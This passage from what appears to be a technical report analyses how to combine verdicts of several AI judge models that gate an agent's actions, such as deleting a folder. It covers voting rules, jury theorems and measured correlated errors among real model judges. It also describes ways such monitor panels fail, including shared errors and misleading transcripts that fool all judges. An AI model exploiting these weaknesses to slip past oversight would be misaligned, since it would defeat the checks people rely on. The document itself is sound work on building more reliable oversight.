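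In the folder example, the thresholds for p, q and "block" must add up to more than six. Simple majorities add up to exactly six, which is not enough.

If the panel must also answer every question, only one set of thresholds works. The thresholds for a proposition and its negation must then add up to exactly n + 1, because a higher total can leave both unaccepted and a lower one can let both through. "Allow" also contradicts "not authorised", so those two thresholds must add up to at least n + 1, which is the same as

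m_p + m_block ≤ n + 1.

The set {p, q, block} requires

m_p + m_q + m_block ≥ 2n + 1.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives m_q ≥ n, so the panel finds that the action can be undone only if every judge votes that it can. The same argument applies to p, and a single vote is then enough to block the action. This is the whole-panel veto described earlier, which blocks the folder deletion and records both criteria as unmet.

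The veto blocks a larger share of acceptable actions as the rubric gains criteria. In the earlier calculation with three judges, each 90% accurate, and two criteria, it blocked 47% of the actions that met both. With six criteria, it would block 85% of the actions that met them all.

Lower thresholds are possible if the panel may leave questions open. List and Pettit required more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, where k is the total number of propositions. List (2013), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, shows that k need only be the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set. For "pass if at least two of three criteria are met", this lowers k from four to three, so a panel of seven needs five votes instead of six to settle a question.

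A high threshold can still produce a contradiction. Philip Pettit used 70% as an illustration, which is high enough for two criteria but not for three. With three criteria, four judges can each reject a different one of "criterion 1 met", "criterion 2 met", "criterion 3 met" and "fail". Each proposition then has 75% support, so the group accepts all four, even though they contradict each other.

Thresholds below unanimity can also leave a conclusion undecided even when the panel has accepted the premises it follows from. Suppose five judges assess the folder deletion with a threshold of four votes. Three accept both criteria, one accepts only p and one accepts only q. The panel finds that the user authorised the action and that it can be undone, but "allow" has only three votes and remains undecided. The program could infer the missing verdict, but it would then allow an action that only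 three of the five judges would allow.

Mixed thresholds are more useful for a safety gate. With two criteria and five judges, the developer can require four votes to find a criterion met and three votes for everything else. The thresholds for p, q and "block" add up to 11, more than the required 10, and the other minimally inconsistent sets pass too. The panel always reaches a verdict by simple majority and never records a finding that contradicts it. A panel of three needs a unanimous vote to find a criterion met and two votes for everything else. In the folder example, this panel blocks the deletion and leaves both criteria open, so the log is consistent but contains no reason for the block. With three or more criteria, a panel of five also needs a unanimous vote to find a criterion met.

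A fixed threshold can block the verdicts of a majority that agrees on everything. If three of five judges submit identical rows, a four-vote threshold may still leave every question open. *Local Supermajorities* (Cariani, 2015) studies two rules that avoid this by basing the threshold partly on the judges' answers. Under both rules, the group accepts any set of judgments that a majority of its members accept.

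### The closest consistent set of answers

A distance-based rule picks the consistent row of answers that differs least from the rows the judges gave. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, which counts the propositions on which two rows differ. The folder example has four consistent rows to compare.

| Candidate row | Distance from Judge 1 | From Judge 2 | From Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
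| authorised, can be undone, allow | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| authorised, cannot be undone, block | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| not authorised, can be undone, block | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| not authorised, cannot be undone, block | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The three judges' own rows tie, so the rule doesn't determine whether to delete the folder. On this rubric, the same tie occurs whenever the majority answers of three judges are contradictory, because all six contradictory tables for three judges and two criteria contain these same three rows in some order. When the majority answers are already consistent, the rule returns them.

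Larger panels produce fewer ties. Suppose seven judges give p and q five votes each and "block" four. Reversing the majority on a criterion adds three to the total distance, since five judges accepted it and two did not. Reversing the majority on the verdict adds only one, so the rule allows the action. Under "all criteria met", the developer can skip the search and reverse whichever majority has the smallest margin. When every judge would block but every criterion passes by majority, as in the earlier table with three criteria, this method keeps the verdict and marks a criterion as unmet.

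A developer has to choose a tie-breaking rule in advance. If the rule treats the judges alike and the two criteria alike, it can't choose between Judge 2's row and Judge 3's, because swapping the criteria turns one into the other. That leaves only "both met, allow", which is also the result of the premise-based procedure. Breaking ties towards blocking makes more sense for actions that can't be undone. Two of the tied rows block the action, and the panel can block it without choosing between them by reporting that the judges disagreed about both criteria.

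The result also depends on which questions the developer includes in the distance. If it covers only the criteria, the totals are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the rule allows the deletion. If the rubric asks for the overall verdict twice in different words, the totals become 6, 5, 5 and 6, and the rule blocks it. Slavkovik notes that the Hamming distance gives every question the same weight, even when some are logically tied to many others. A duplicate question in a rubric can therefore decide a case. Instead of repeating the verdict question, a developer could give it slightly more weight, which would make the rule block in the folder example.

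In the worst case, the rule is hard to compute. Endriss and colleagues proved that finding the closest row is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a program could solve quickly if it could use a solver for NP problems a number of times that grows at most with the logarithm of the problem's size. Quota rules and the premise-based procedure need little more than counting. This difference hardly matters for an ordinary rubric, because twenty independent criteria give about a million consistent rows, and a program can check each against the vote totals. For larger rubrics, Endriss and colleagues translate the problem into an integer program that standard optimisation software can try to solve, with a yes-or-no variable for each part of each logical formula.

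### Settling the questions in order

A priority rule takes the propositions one at a time. If the earlier answers already determine the answer to the next proposition, the panel records that answer, and otherwise it votes. This guarantees a consistent result, but in the folder example the result depends entirely on which proposition comes last.

| Settled last | Panel's answers |
|---|---|
| Overall verdict | authorised, can be undone, allow |
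| Reversibility | authorised, cannot be undone, block |
| Authorisation | not authorised, can be undone, block |

These are the three rows that tied under the distance rule. Each order overrules one two-to-one majority, and the premise-based procedure is the order that settles the verdict last.

The order matters even between the two versions that block. An agent told that the action can't be undone might make a backup, even though two judges found that it could be undone. An agent told that it lacks authorisation would ask the user. Dietrich and List show that a sequential quota rule gives the same result in every order only if the corresponding ordinary quota rule meets the relevant conditions for rationality. So whenever a developer needs a priority rule, its order can matter. They also show that a rule whose result depends on the order can be manipulated.

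The ranked agenda rule uses the votes to set the order. It starts with the answer that has the most support and adds the others in descending order, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2014), in *Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments*, defend such rules on the ground that a panel should keep its best-supported answers. With the seven judges above, the rule accepts p and q, which have five votes each, and rejects "block", which has four. In the folder example, p, q and "block" have two votes each, so this rule also ends in a tie.

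The ranked rule and the distance rule can give different results on larger agendas. Slavkovik works through an example with 17 judges in which the panel can remove a contradiction by reversing either one answer that won 11 to 6 or two answers that each won 10 to 7. The distance rule reverses the single answer, because its margin of 5 is smaller than the other two margins combined, which total 6. The ranked rule keeps that answer and reverses the other two, because 11 votes is more than 10.

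Unlike the premise-based procedure, the ranked rule never overrules a unanimous answer. Every judge's row contains all the unanimous answers, so these answers can't contradict each other, and the rule accepts them first. Everaere and colleagues give an example with six judges that fits a rubric with five criteria. All six judges would fail the output, but most of them consider each criterion met, with four votes for the first and five for each of the others. The premise-based procedure therefore passes the output, while the ranked rule fails it and marks the first criterion as unmet.

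That result has a drawback, which the same authors accept. In their second case, the same four judges accept the first criterion and the same two reject it, but the majority answers are consistent, so the panel finds the criterion met. A reviewer who looked only at the votes on that criterion couldn't tell what the panel had decided.

### Leaving the question open

Perhaps the simplest option is to take ordinary majorities and ask a person whenever they contradict each other. In the folder example, the agent would pause and ask the user. In the earlier model of three judges with shared mistakes, the majorities contradict each other in 2.8% of cases, whereas requiring a unanimous verdict would leave 17% open. The log also records which criterion each dissenting judge rejected, so the question put to the person can be specific.

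A judge may also leave a question open. Slavkovik points out that an abstention can mean different things, using the example of a robot that must report whether it heard a sound. It may abstain because the noise was exactly at its threshold or because its microphone is broken. Only the first abstention is evidence that the panel should use. AI judges also need separate answers for these cases, such as "the evidence conflicts" and "there is no evidence".

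Even when judges have those answers available, a majority vote can discard them. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this with a panel of three fact-checking judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". The instructions strongly encouraged "conflicting" for mixed evidence and gave three worked examples of it. The panel still chose "supports" or "refutes" for 28 of the 150 claims that the dataset labelled as conflicting.

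Xu had all three votes for 27 of those cases. In 14, all three judges chose the same direction. In the other 13, two judges chose a direction and outvoted a third that had declined to choose one. This was a single question with four answers, so no logical contradiction arose, but majority voting hid one judge's warning in nearly half of these errors.

Xu also tried a panel that returned "conflicting" if any judge did. The number of conflicting claims on which it wrongly chose a direction fell from 28 to 15, but the number it classified correctly out of 100 claims with clear evidence also fell, from 78 to 67. That would be a good trade if the alternative were an irreversible deletion and the user were available to answer, but probably a bad one for a benchmark with thousands of claims. The labels are also uncertain. Two people independently reviewed 20 claims, and there were none that both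 considered conflicting.

Asking the judges a different question might have corrected the 14 unanimous cases, which no way of counting the verdicts could have done. Xu asked two newer judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, whether the evidence contained material both for and against the claim, without showing them their earlier verdicts. Among the conflicting claims that each had judged supported or refuted, Terra answered yes on 29 of 44 and Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. On claims they had correctly classified as supported or refuted, they answered yes about 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. Developers who want judges to flag conflicts should therefore consider making "does the evidence conflict?" a separate criterion.

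### When judges differ only in strictness

Majority voting gives a consistent result without correction if the judges can be ordered on a single scale. For example, a lenient judge might find both criteria met, a middle judge only authorisation, and a strict judge neither.

| | Authorised? | Can be undone? | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | yes | yes | allow |
| Middle judge | yes | no | block |
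| Strict judge | no | no | block |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **no** | **block** |

Under the unidimensional alignment described earlier, the judges can be ordered so that, for each proposition, those who accept it are all at one end and those who reject it are all at the other. On an odd panel, the majority always includes the middle judge, so the majority answers match that judge's and are consistent. When judges differ only in strictness, those who accept a criterion are always at the lenient end. If meeting more criteria never hurts an output, the judges who pass the output are also at the lenient end, so the developer needs to check only the criteria for this pattern. The folder example doesn't fit, because Judges 2 and 3 are strict about different criteria.

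Alignment is sufficient for consistent majority answers, but not necessary. *Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List, 2010) gives several other sufficient conditions, some of which don't involve ordering the judges. For the folder rubric, it is enough that no judge accepts both p and q. Any two majorities share at least one judge, so p and q can't both win a majority.

The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* provides enough data to test alignment on real judges. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of assertions, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. These figures suggest a scale of strictness with GPT-5.4 in the middle, but they don't establish one, because three judges with these pass rates could be passing quite different assertions.

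The disagreements between pairs of judges settle the matter. When three judges answer yes or no, either all three agree or one stands alone. GPT-5.4 disagreed with Claude on 11.1% of assertions and with Gemini on 14.0%, while Claude and Gemini disagreed on 22.0%. Adding GPT-5.4's two rates counts the cases where it stood alone twice and the cases where either of the others stood alone once. Subtracting the third rate leaves only the first group, still counted twice, so GPT-5.4 stood alone on

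(11.1 + 14.0 − 22.0) / 2 ≈ 1.6%

of assertions. If the three judges had kept their pass rates but answered independently, the figure would have been about 24%.

Perfect alignment also requires that Claude never fail an assertion that Gemini passes. Claude failed 36.5% of assertions, and the share that both judges failed was also 36.5%, so Claude almost never failed an assertion that Gemini passed. The two judges' verdicts therefore come very close to fitting a single scale.

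Even rare exceptions can add up over a long rubric. The pass rates and disagreements imply that about 1.7% of assertions break the order. If these exceptions were spread evenly, at least one would appear in about 10% of rubrics with six criteria and about half of those with 45 criteria, the average for the benchmark's harder questions. A rubric with an exception loses the guarantee of a consistent result, though it doesn't always produce a contradiction.

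A drawback of alignment is that the panel adds very little. The majority verdict matched GPT-5.4's on about 98% of assertions, so running that judge alone would have given nearly the same results for the cost of one model. The developer would have needed the other two only to find out which judge was in the middle.

The Office judges all answered the same kind of question: whether a response states a given fact. A rubric that mixes authorisation with reversibility gives judges more room to be strict about different things, and pass rates pooled over all the criteria would hide this. For each criterion, a developer should calculate how often each judge disagrees with all the others, and check that the same judge is in the middle every time.

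## How often the combined verdict is right

A panel's verdicts can be consistent and still be wrong. Developers mostly add judges hoping that the combined verdict will be right more often, and the classic argument that this works is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of judges, at least three, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each judge has the same probability of being right, above one half but below 1, and their errors are statistically independent. The majority is then right more often than any one judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats this as the first and simplest of a family of results that make different assumptions about the voters.

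With n judges, the chance of a correct majority is

M = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where j, the number of judges who are right, runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j judges out of n.

If three judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. That figure rises to 94.2% with five such judges and 98.0% with nine. Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is usually wrong. If three judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

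### Three judges and two criteria

*Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) uses the theorem to compare voting on the parts of a decision with voting on the whole. An earlier version, *Democracy and Argument*, gives an example with the same form as the folder deletion, in which a university department grants tenure only to candidates who are good enough at both teaching and research.

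In their model, each judge is right about each criterion with probability p, whether or not the criterion is met. All errors are independent, both between judges and between criteria. With three judges and p at 80%, the verdicts are right this often:

| Criteria the action really meets | Right verdict | One judge | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | allow | 64.0% | 80.3% | 70.5% |
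| One | block | 84.0% | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Neither | block | 96.0% | 98.9% | 99.5% |

If the action meets both criteria, the premise-based procedure gives the right verdict only when the majority is right about each criterion, which happens 80.3% of the time (0.896 × 0.896). Under the conclusion-based procedure, a judge votes to allow the action only if it is right about both criteria, which happens 64% of the time. The majority of the three judges is then right 70.5% of the time.

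If the action meets only one criterion, the premise-based procedure wrongly allows it when the majority is right about the met criterion and wrong about the other, which happens 9.3% of the time. A single judge makes this combination of judgments 16% of the time, but at least two of the three do so only 6.9% of the time. If the action meets neither criterion, a judge has to be wrong about both to allow it, so both procedures are almost always right.

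The two procedures differ only when the panel's majorities contradict each other, so the gaps between them in the table (9.8, 2.5 and 0.6 percentage points) show how often that happens in the three situations. The conclusion-based procedure stops more bad actions only because it blocks more actions of every kind.

The gap widens with longer rubrics. Suppose an output must meet six criteria and three judges are each right 90% of the time on each. If the output meets all six, the premise-based procedure passes it 84.3% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure only 54.7%. If it fails one criterion, the premise-based procedure fails it 97.6% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 99.0%. At 80% accuracy, the conclusion-based procedure passes only 17.0% of the outputs that meet all six, whereas a single judge would pass 26.2%. Adding judges makes the verdict on these outputs worse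 because each judge usually fails them, even though it is usually right about each criterion.

### Base rates and the cost of errors

Which procedure is right more often depends on how many of the proposed actions are good. In the contradiction shown in the folder table, each criterion has two "yes" votes and one "no". When the judges are equally accurate, the "no" cancels one "yes", leaving the evidence of a single "yes". If half of all actions meet each criterion and judges are right 80% of the time, each criterion has an 80% chance of being met. The action then has a 64% chance of meeting both, so allowing it is more likely to be right than blocking it.

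More generally, let q be the share of actions that meet each criterion, and suppose that meeting one has no bearing on meeting the other. With three judges and two criteria, the premise-based procedure is right more often exactly when

q/(1 − q) × p/(1 − p) > 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

For judges who are right 80% of the time, this requires q to be above 37.6%. The threshold is 61.7% for judges who are right 60% of the time and 21.2% for judges who are right 90% of the time.

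Some errors are also more harmful than others. Wrongly deleting a folder may be far worse than asking the user an unnecessary question. The last column of this table, again for judges with 80% accuracy, gives the ratio of harms at which the two procedures do equally well. If wrongly allowing an action is more than this many times as harmful as wrongly blocking one, the conclusion-based procedure is better.

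| Share of actions meeting each criterion | Premise-based accuracy | Conclusion-based accuracy | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.5% | 96.3% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 90.1% | 89.1% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 82.3% | 74.8% | 17.8 |

At 50%, the procedures differ in accuracy by only one percentage point, so a developer with even a mild preference for caution would choose the conclusion-based one. At 90%, about 95% of the extra blocks from the conclusion-based procedure are mistakes, so a developer would prefer it only if they considered a wrong deletion at least about 18 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

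A developer reading labelled disagreements should also consider how bad each kind of error is. If wrongly allowing an action is ten times as bad as wrongly blocking it, the premise-based procedure is worth using only if people would allow more than 10/11 (91%) of the actions on which the procedures differ. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is half.

Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the premise-based procedure is right more often than the conclusion-based procedure for most combinations of p, q and panel size. The latter does better when the panel is small, the judges are weak and few cases meet the criteria. Its advantage comes from reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons, which can happen only when the right verdict is to block.

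### Being right for the right reasons

Suppose an action is neither authorised nor reversible, and the panel finds that it is authorised but irreversible. Blocking the action is correct, but the finding that it is authorised is false. An agent that relied on both findings might make a backup and try again, still without permission.

In the example with 80% accuracy, the premise-based procedure gets both criteria right 80.3% of the time, whatever the truth about the action. When the action meets neither criterion, the procedure's verdict is right 98.9% of the time, so in nearly a fifth of such cases the verdict is right but at least one finding is false. For the conclusion-based procedure, Bovens and Rabinowicz count a verdict as right for the right reasons if a majority of the judges are right about both criteria, which happens 70.5% of the time.

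By this standard, the premise-based procedure can never do worse. If a majority of judges are right about both criteria, that majority is right about each one, so the premise-based findings are right too. The findings can also be right when no majority is right about both criteria, because different majorities can be right about each. The difference can be large in big panels. With 101 judges who are each right about each criterion 65% of the time, the premise-based procedure gets both criteria right 99.8% of the time, but a majority of the judges are right about both only about 6% of the time.

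This argument doesn't require the judges' errors to be independent, so it is a safer reason to choose the premise-based procedure than any of the percentages above, at least when an agent acts on the panel's findings or a developer uses them as rewards. For a gate that only allows or blocks, a right verdict reached for the wrong reason is just as good as one reached for the right reason.

### Nine judges who make the same mistakes

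Condorcet's theorem gives its strongest guarantee when judges' errors are independent, and Kohli measured how far real AI judges fall short of independence. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The pairs came from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human answers per pair, and Kohli treated the most common human answer as correct.

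Kohli summarised the overlap between the judges' errors as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄),

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. It averaged 0.391, so the nine judges supplied 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could supply more than about 2.6. The formula comes from survey statistics and measures how much averaging reduces random variation, so it doesn't mean that two independent judges would have had exactly the panel's accuracy.

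The majority was right on 72.0% of the items. To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli simulated a panel with the same error rates but drew each vote separately. The simulation allowed for differences in how much people disagreed about each item, and its majority was right about 94% of the time.

The panel was right more often than its average member, which scored 67.5%, but its best member, Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8% alone. On two other ChaosNLI tasks, the best judge beat the panel 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Rao and Callison-Burch's three-judge combination also did worse than the best single judge on whole rubrics.

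When all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem, since the two judges in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

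Some of these shared errors may be shared readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and counted a judge as wrong if it gave the second most common human answer. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a test with fixed correct answers.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that Condorcet's theorem requires the truth itself to be the last common influence on the votes. Jurors usually share a later influence, the evidence. AI judges that read the same transcript do too, so a misleading transcript can fool all of them.

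### What 32 judges add

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 mostly newer models from ten providers. By Kohli's formula, the larger panel still had only about two effective votes on each of three ChaosNLI tasks. Li and colleagues also estimated how many randomly chosen people the panel was worth. These estimates were higher and varied with what they compared.

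| Measure | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, from errors against the most common human answer | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Number of people whose answers would match the full human distribution equally well | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Number of people whose deviations from that distribution would be equally varied | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% between three answers. Effective votes depend only on whether each judge gives the most common answer. The other two measures also distinguish between the 30% answer and the 10% answer. Li and colleagues measured closeness by the squared distance between the panel's distribution of answers and the human distribution. If one randomly chosen person has an expected squared distance of J and the panel has E, the panel is equivalent to J/E people.

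The variety measure in the last row differs from closeness because it uses squared correlations and ignores how large the judges' deviations are. If people split evenly on a set of yes-or-no items, two judges who always give opposite answers together match the human distribution perfectly, while two who always agree match it no better than one judge. Squaring removes the difference between correlations of −1 and 1, so the variety measure gives both pairs the same score as a single judge.

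For a panel that votes on yes-or-no criteria, effective votes are the most relevant of the three measures, since the developer cares about errors. Closeness matters more if the panel is meant to reproduce the range of human opinion. High variety alone is a weak reason to choose a panel, because the judges can differ from one another in many ways and all be far from the human answers.

Choosing judges more carefully seems more promising than adding more of them. Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five or seven judges on the three tasks and on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. For both panel sizes and on all four datasets, some other panel was both more accurate and more varied than the panel of the most accurate individual judges. On two of the datasets, the seven most accurate judges did worse as a panel than the five most accurate.

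Li and colleagues improved on the obvious panel by swapping at most two members. When they chose the swaps for accuracy, the panels gained 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. When they chose them for variety and required only some gain in accuracy, the panels gained 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed under this second rule ranked in the top six for individual accuracy and the replacements ranked 15th or lower, so several strong judges were evidently giving much the same verdicts.

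These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same 1,000 items. The best of several thousand candidate panels will lead partly by luck. A developer can avoid this bias by choosing the panel on one set of labelled cases and measuring its accuracy on another.

### Asking one judge several times

A cheaper alternative to a panel is to ask the same judge repeatedly and take the majority verdict. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They used yes-or-no rubric criteria, which are closer to this report's subject than sentence pairs are. Their benchmark has 2,458 cases, each with one criterion and a human label. The judges assess either research reports or records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

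The repeated-voting test used six models and a fifth of the benchmark. Accuracy rose for both kinds of material, and more for the coding records. Most of the gain came within three to five votes, after which accuracy barely changed.

Condorcet's formula explains why the gains stop. Each time a judge assesses a given output on a given criterion, it has some probability of being right. If that probability is 80%, taking the majority of five votes raises it to 94.2%. But repetition makes the verdict less accurate where the judge is usually wrong, with five votes lowering a probability of 40% to 31.7%, and it changes nothing where the judge always gives the same answer.

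With long records, extra calls may help more if each covers a single criterion. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria into one request about a coding record, every model they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. Rao and Callison-Burch found no such drop on their material, so record length probably matters.

Judges also appear to err more independently on the benchmark than on ChaosNLI. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the best judges, and the errors of any two of them overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. If overlap means the share of the two judges' combined errors that both made, these figures imply error correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.25. Three judges would then provide about two effective votes, compared with 1.7 at Kohli's correlation. Peng and colleagues had removed criteria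 that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, which may be partly why the judges shared fewer errors.

### Estimating which judges err together

If judges share errors, giving less weight to votes that repeat each other might make the combined verdict more accurate. Kohli tried three established ways of weighting votes. The two stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted under independence. The third, which used the correlations between judges, was erratic. It closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on another dataset.

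Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, had more success with a model borrowed from the physics of magnets. Let Jᵢ be 1 if judge i votes yes and 0 if it votes no, and let y be the true answer. The probability of a whole pattern of votes is proportional to

exp(Σ hᵢJᵢ + Σ WᵢₖJᵢJₖ),

where the second sum covers each pair of judges once. The number hᵢ reflects how readily judge i votes yes, and Wᵢₖ is positive if judges i and k tend to vote yes together. Both can take different values when the true answer is yes and when it is no. A program estimates them from the votes alone, without human labels, and then calculates which answer is more likely.

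If the links between judges are the same whichever answer is true, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for redundancy. If the links differ, the pattern of agreement is also evidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an extreme example in which every judge votes yes half the time whatever the truth, so a single vote carries no information. The judges nearly all vote the same way when the true answer is yes, but split when it is no. A rule based only on the size of the majority becomes almost perfect as the panel grows, while any rule that assumes independence does no better than guessing. They also prove that a similar gap between the rules can persist when each judge is better than chance.

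They tested the method with six judges on three yes-or-no tasks.

| Task | Model with links that depend on the answer | Model with fixed links | Weighted majority | Plain majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 90% | 88% | 82% | 80% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 79% | 77% | 72% | 69% |
| Is a summary correct? | 68% | 64% | 61% | 60% |

These gains of 8 to 10 points over plain majority suggest that Kohli was too pessimistic in concluding that changing how votes are combined can't make up for shared errors. Kohli's methods gave each judge a weight, whereas the most successful model here also used the pattern of agreement between pairs of judges. But the table has no column for the best single judge, which beat or nearly matched Kohli's panel on every dataset. A developer should make that comparison before adopting the more complicated method. The model also needs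 plenty of data. With six judges, it has 43 numbers to estimate, and the results above used 1,000 to 3,000 cases.

### Judges who only tend to be competent

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend Condorcet's theorem to several connected questions and to answers on a scale. They use the median answer, which for yes-or-no questions is the majority answer. Their ideal case assumes that the judges are independent and equally reliable, and that on every question each judge has a better than even chance of not overestimating the true value, and likewise of not underestimating it. As the panel grows, the median becomes more likely to be right on every question, with a probability that approaches certainty. The chance of a contradiction also approaches zero, because the true answers are consistent with each other.

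The overall verdict counts as one of those questions, and rubrics usually break the assumption there. A judge that is right about each of six criteria 80% of the time is right about the verdict on a fully satisfactory output only 26% of the time. In large panels, this makes the contradictions that List described nearly certain.

Dietrich and List consider the ideal assumptions very unrealistic for another reason. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, describe a basic tension between independence and competence. The judges' errors become independent only when we hold fixed everything that influences all the judges, including misleading evidence. But once the evidence is fixed, we can no longer plausibly assume that every judge is more likely to be right than wrong in every case.

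Dietrich and List therefore let a judge's chance of being right vary from case to case. A judge "tends to be competent" on a yes-or-no question if, for every ε above zero, its chance of being right is at least as likely to be ½ + ε as ½ − ε. They prove that larger panels are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but that their accuracy stays below 100% unless the judges are competent in every case. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) reported a similar result earlier.

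Suppose 90% of outputs are straightforward, and each judge is right about them 80% of the time. The other 10% are misleading, and each judge is right about those only 20% of the time. Overall, one judge is right 74% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 82% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 88% of the time. No panel can exceed 90%, because adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong about misleading outputs. To do better, a developer has to give the judges better evidence, for instance by letting them check whether a backup exists instead of trusting the agent's description of it.

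### From single questions to linked criteria

The experiments by Kohli, Li and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and Balasubramanian and colleagues all measured accuracy on one question at a time. None derived an overall verdict from several criteria, and the accuracy of such a verdict can't be calculated from the accuracy on each criterion alone. Suppose a panel's majority is right about each of six criteria 90% of the time. If its errors on different criteria are independent, it gets all six right 53% of the time. The figure could be anywhere from 40% to 90% depending on how the errors overlap, and it is highest when the panel makes all its mistakes on the same few outputs.

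The theorem about judges who tend to be competent doesn't carry over to derived verdicts either. In a contrived but possible case, there are two criteria and every output meets both. The evidence is misleading about only the first criterion for 40% of outputs, about only the second for another 40%, and about neither for the remaining 20%. Judges are again right 80% of the time when the evidence is sound and 20% when it is misleading. As the panel grows from a single judge, its accuracy on each criterion rises from 56% towards 60%, but the chance that it gets both right, and so passes the output, falls from 25.6% towards 20%.

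If shared errors take a simple form, they don't change the choice between the two main procedures. Suppose the three judges in the earlier example give identical sets of answers in 39% of cases and otherwise answer independently, which matches Kohli's average error correlation. For actions that meet both criteria, the premise-based procedure is right 73.9% of the time and the conclusion-based one 67.9%. For actions that meet only one, the figures are 88.1% and 89.6%. Both gaps are smaller than under independence, but they shrink in the same proportion, so the procedures still break even at the same base rate and the same relative severity of false positives and false negatives.

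Misleading evidence makes the premise-based verdict less reliable in contradictory cases. With three judges and two criteria, a contradiction requires a two-to-one vote that each criterion is met, so the verdict's accuracy in these cases depends on how often such split votes are right. If the majority's errors on the two criteria are independent, the premise-based verdict is right in more than half of contradictory cases only if split votes are right more than 71% of the time. Judges with a constant 80% accuracy were well above this threshold when half of all actions met each criterion. In the example where 10% of the outputs mislead the judges, split votes are right 74% of the time, so both findings are right in 55% of contradictory cases instead of 64%. The break-even cost ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.2.

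Kohli's data suggest that real split votes may be even less reliable. When the nine judges disagreed at all, their majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Two findings with that accuracy would both be right about 40% of the time, so the conclusion-based procedure would be right more often on contradictory cases. Kohli's judges chose between three answers on deliberately difficult items, so the 63.1% figure may not apply to clear rubric criteria. A developer can measure the equivalent figure by having people label a sample of the criteria that passed by two votes to one.

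A model like that of Balasubramanian and colleagues could also help with linked criteria, but whether the result is consistent depends on where the developer uses it. If the model replaces the majority vote on each criterion and the program then applies the decision rule, the result is consistent. If it estimates the criteria and the overall verdict separately, it is another issue-by-issue rule, and its overall verdict can contradict its verdicts on the criteria. A more ambitious version would treat all the judges' answers to all the criteria as one pattern and estimate which combination of criteria the output really meets. With three judges and two criteria, there are six votes, four possible combinations and 87 numbers to estimate, so this version would suit a system that logs thousands of cases better than a new one.

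## When judges give scores instead of verdicts

Reward models and many rubrics produce numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. With scores, the equivalent of a contradiction is a mismatch between the panel's overall score and the one its criterion scores imply. Whether a mismatch can occur depends on how the developer combines scores across criteria and across judges.

### When the order makes no difference

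Mismatches never occur if each judge's overall score is a fixed weighted sum and the developer averages the judges. Let xᵢⱼ be the score that judge i gives on criterion j, wⱼ the weight of that criterion, and n the number of judges. Judge i's overall score is Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ, and the average of these scores is

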